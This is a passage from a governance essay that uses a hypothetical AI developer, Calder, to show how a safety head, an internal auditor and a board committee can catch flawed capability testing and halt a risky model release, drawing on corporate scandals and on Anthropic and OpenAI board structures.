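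From day 5 to day 8, the testers run the attempts while the auditor reads old versions of both documents and interviews three testers separately. The time limit is in the manual, as the safety head said, and not in the framework. But the safety head had approved it eight months earlier to save computing time, after a tester objected in writing, and hadn't mentioned this to the directors. The auditor adds that four days were enough to establish these facts but not to judge the rest of the testing.

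By day 9 the model has succeeded in 54 of the 200 attempts, or 27 percent, with a plausible range of about 21 to 33 percent. The chief executive now accepts that the model is over the threshold, but wants to launch on time and add the safeguards within a month. The committee hears this argument with everyone present, then meets with the safety head alone again. It halts the release until staff have built and tested the required safeguards, which the safety head expects to take three weeks. It also orders a full audit of the testing manual and records that the chief executive disagreed.

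If the safety head alone had reported to the committee, the directors would probably still have halted the release, but they might never have learned who set the two-hour limit. If the auditor alone had reported to it, the directors might not have heard about the 26 percent result until day 53, 41 days after the launch, unless someone had thought to tell the auditor. Meeting early also limited the delay a false alarm could cause. If the larger test had come in at 10 percent, Calder could still have launched on day 12.

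### Self-review

Gomez and colleagues warn that outsiders may see a company's own auditors as "marking one's own homework". The criticism applies more strongly to the safety head, who at Calder had approved the disputed test limit. Calder hired the auditor for this reason, but a suitable one is hard to find because someone from the safety team couldn't check much of the team's work for a year, and someone from a bank might not recognise a bad test.

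Outside specialists can help, but only to a point. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's internal analysis of whether its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to questions about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. A review like that can find a weak argument but will probably miss a false answer. An auditor inside the company can check the answers against the records, so Calder needs both an internal auditor and outside specialists.

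Labeling the safety head's papers as management's view would also make the directors less likely to mistake them for an independent check.

### The board's informant

People expect an auditor to report on them, but a safety head needs colleagues to share half-finished results and ask for help when a safeguard isn't working. If colleagues come to see the safety head as the board's informant, they may stop doing so, leaving the safety head with little to tell the directors. This is a conjecture that no one has measured at AI companies. But the experiment on reporting lines suggests that even auditors become more guarded when their audience is the audit committee, and researchers have less reason than auditors to accept being watched.

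The automatic triggers are the best reply, because nobody has to decide to inform on anyone. A tester whose result crosses a threshold knows the chair will hear about it within a day, whoever the safety head is and however well that person gets on with the research team. For other matters, the safety head can routinely talk to the responsible manager first and say if the matter will go to the committee, unless the manager's own honesty is in question.

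Some researchers will probably still tell the safety head less than they used to. The auditor could ask researchers in confidence once a year whether they hold things back from the safety head, and tell the committee if more of them say yes.

### Directors who can't judge the science

At WorldCom, some directors without accounting training found Sullivan's theory reasonable until KPMG rejected it. Directors who aren't AI researchers could be just as easy to persuade. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows how to weigh evidence about whether a product is safe, but neither man is an AI researcher.

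OpenAI has technical knowledge to draw on besides Kolter's. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But few researchers of his standing are available, and many have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

Calder's directors asked where a rule came from, noticed that two executives gave different answers, and sent someone to check. A careful director from any industry could do the same without knowing how the model broke into networks. Directors could also hire their own expert to read the safety head's papers, much as WorldCom's audit committee relied on KPMG.

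This reply is weaker when there is no threshold. Calder's dispute was easy to settle because the framework set a numerical threshold. If the framework had only required a convincing argument that the risk was acceptable, as Anthropic's policy now mostly does for future models, the directors would have had two experts disagreeing and no obvious fact to check. They could still ask what evidence each side would accept, but they might have to decide before anyone could collect it. A cautious committee would then probably extend the hold, and one worried about competitors would probably end it.

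### What the safety head never hears

The safety head at Calder learned about the 26 percent result because the tester mentioned it. If the tester had worked for the head of research, a manager might have dismissed the longer test as unofficial and told nobody. The safety head could then have sincerely assured the directors in private that the model was below the threshold. Julian was in a similar position at Wells Fargo, where for months he didn't know that a subordinate had narrowed the branch audit.

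Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors can detect a gap like this between written procedures and practice only from what they call operational information, such as interviews, incident records and watching staff at work. Calder's charter therefore lets both officers question employees without a manager present. The auditor might pick ten testers at random each quarter and ask whether they had run any tests that didn't appear in the official results.

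Calder could also automatically copy every result from certain tests to a record that managers can't edit. This resembles the continuous auditing that Gomez and colleagues describe, in which software checks controls all the time, but they note that someone then has to check the software. An engineer who wanted to keep a result out of the record could run the test on a different system, so the interviews would still be necessary.

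This design doesn't help if nobody runs the test that would reveal a problem. At Calder, one tester ran it out of curiosity, with a time limit of eight hours instead of two. Schuett proposes that auditors examine how a company chooses its tests. Such an audit might have exposed the two-hour limit months earlier, but an auditor who shared the safety team's assumptions could easily have missed it too.

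### Founders who control the votes

Calder's committee can protect the safety head only while its members keep their seats, and a founder with most of the votes can replace them. According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett says one of the main problems with internal audit for AI is that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

Anthropic's structure deals with part of this. According to Stokel-Walker, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that clearly requires executives to defer to the board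 on whether to release a dangerous model.

The founders also have influence on the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs it, according to Anthropic's filing. KSL reports that she also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows. But no founder sits on the safety and risk committee, and Narasimhan owes his seat to the Trust. If Calder had a founder with most of the votes, it could copy this by filling its safety committee only with directors the founder does not elect. The Facebook order similarly protects members of the privacy committee from Zuckerberg.

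A founder may refuse to give up that much control. The IIA has a precedent from government, where the body that oversees the auditors often can't hire or dismiss anyone. The audit charter there has to record what the organisation does instead to achieve the same purpose. Calder's founder could keep the final decision on dismissing the safety head but agree to give the committee 30 days' notice and let the directors meet the safety head alone during that time. This wouldn't save the safety head's job, but the directors would hear what the safety head knew before the founder could remove the safety head or the directors.

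Independent directors can also want a launch as much as the founder does. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", referring to the OpenAI directors who serve on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. She added that outsiders struggle to tell how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little. Calder could publish its charter and, once a year, report the number of private sessions, holds and refused requests for records, and name any director who left the safety committee. A founder could still replace the committee after an unwelcome decision, but employees and investors could see that it had happened.
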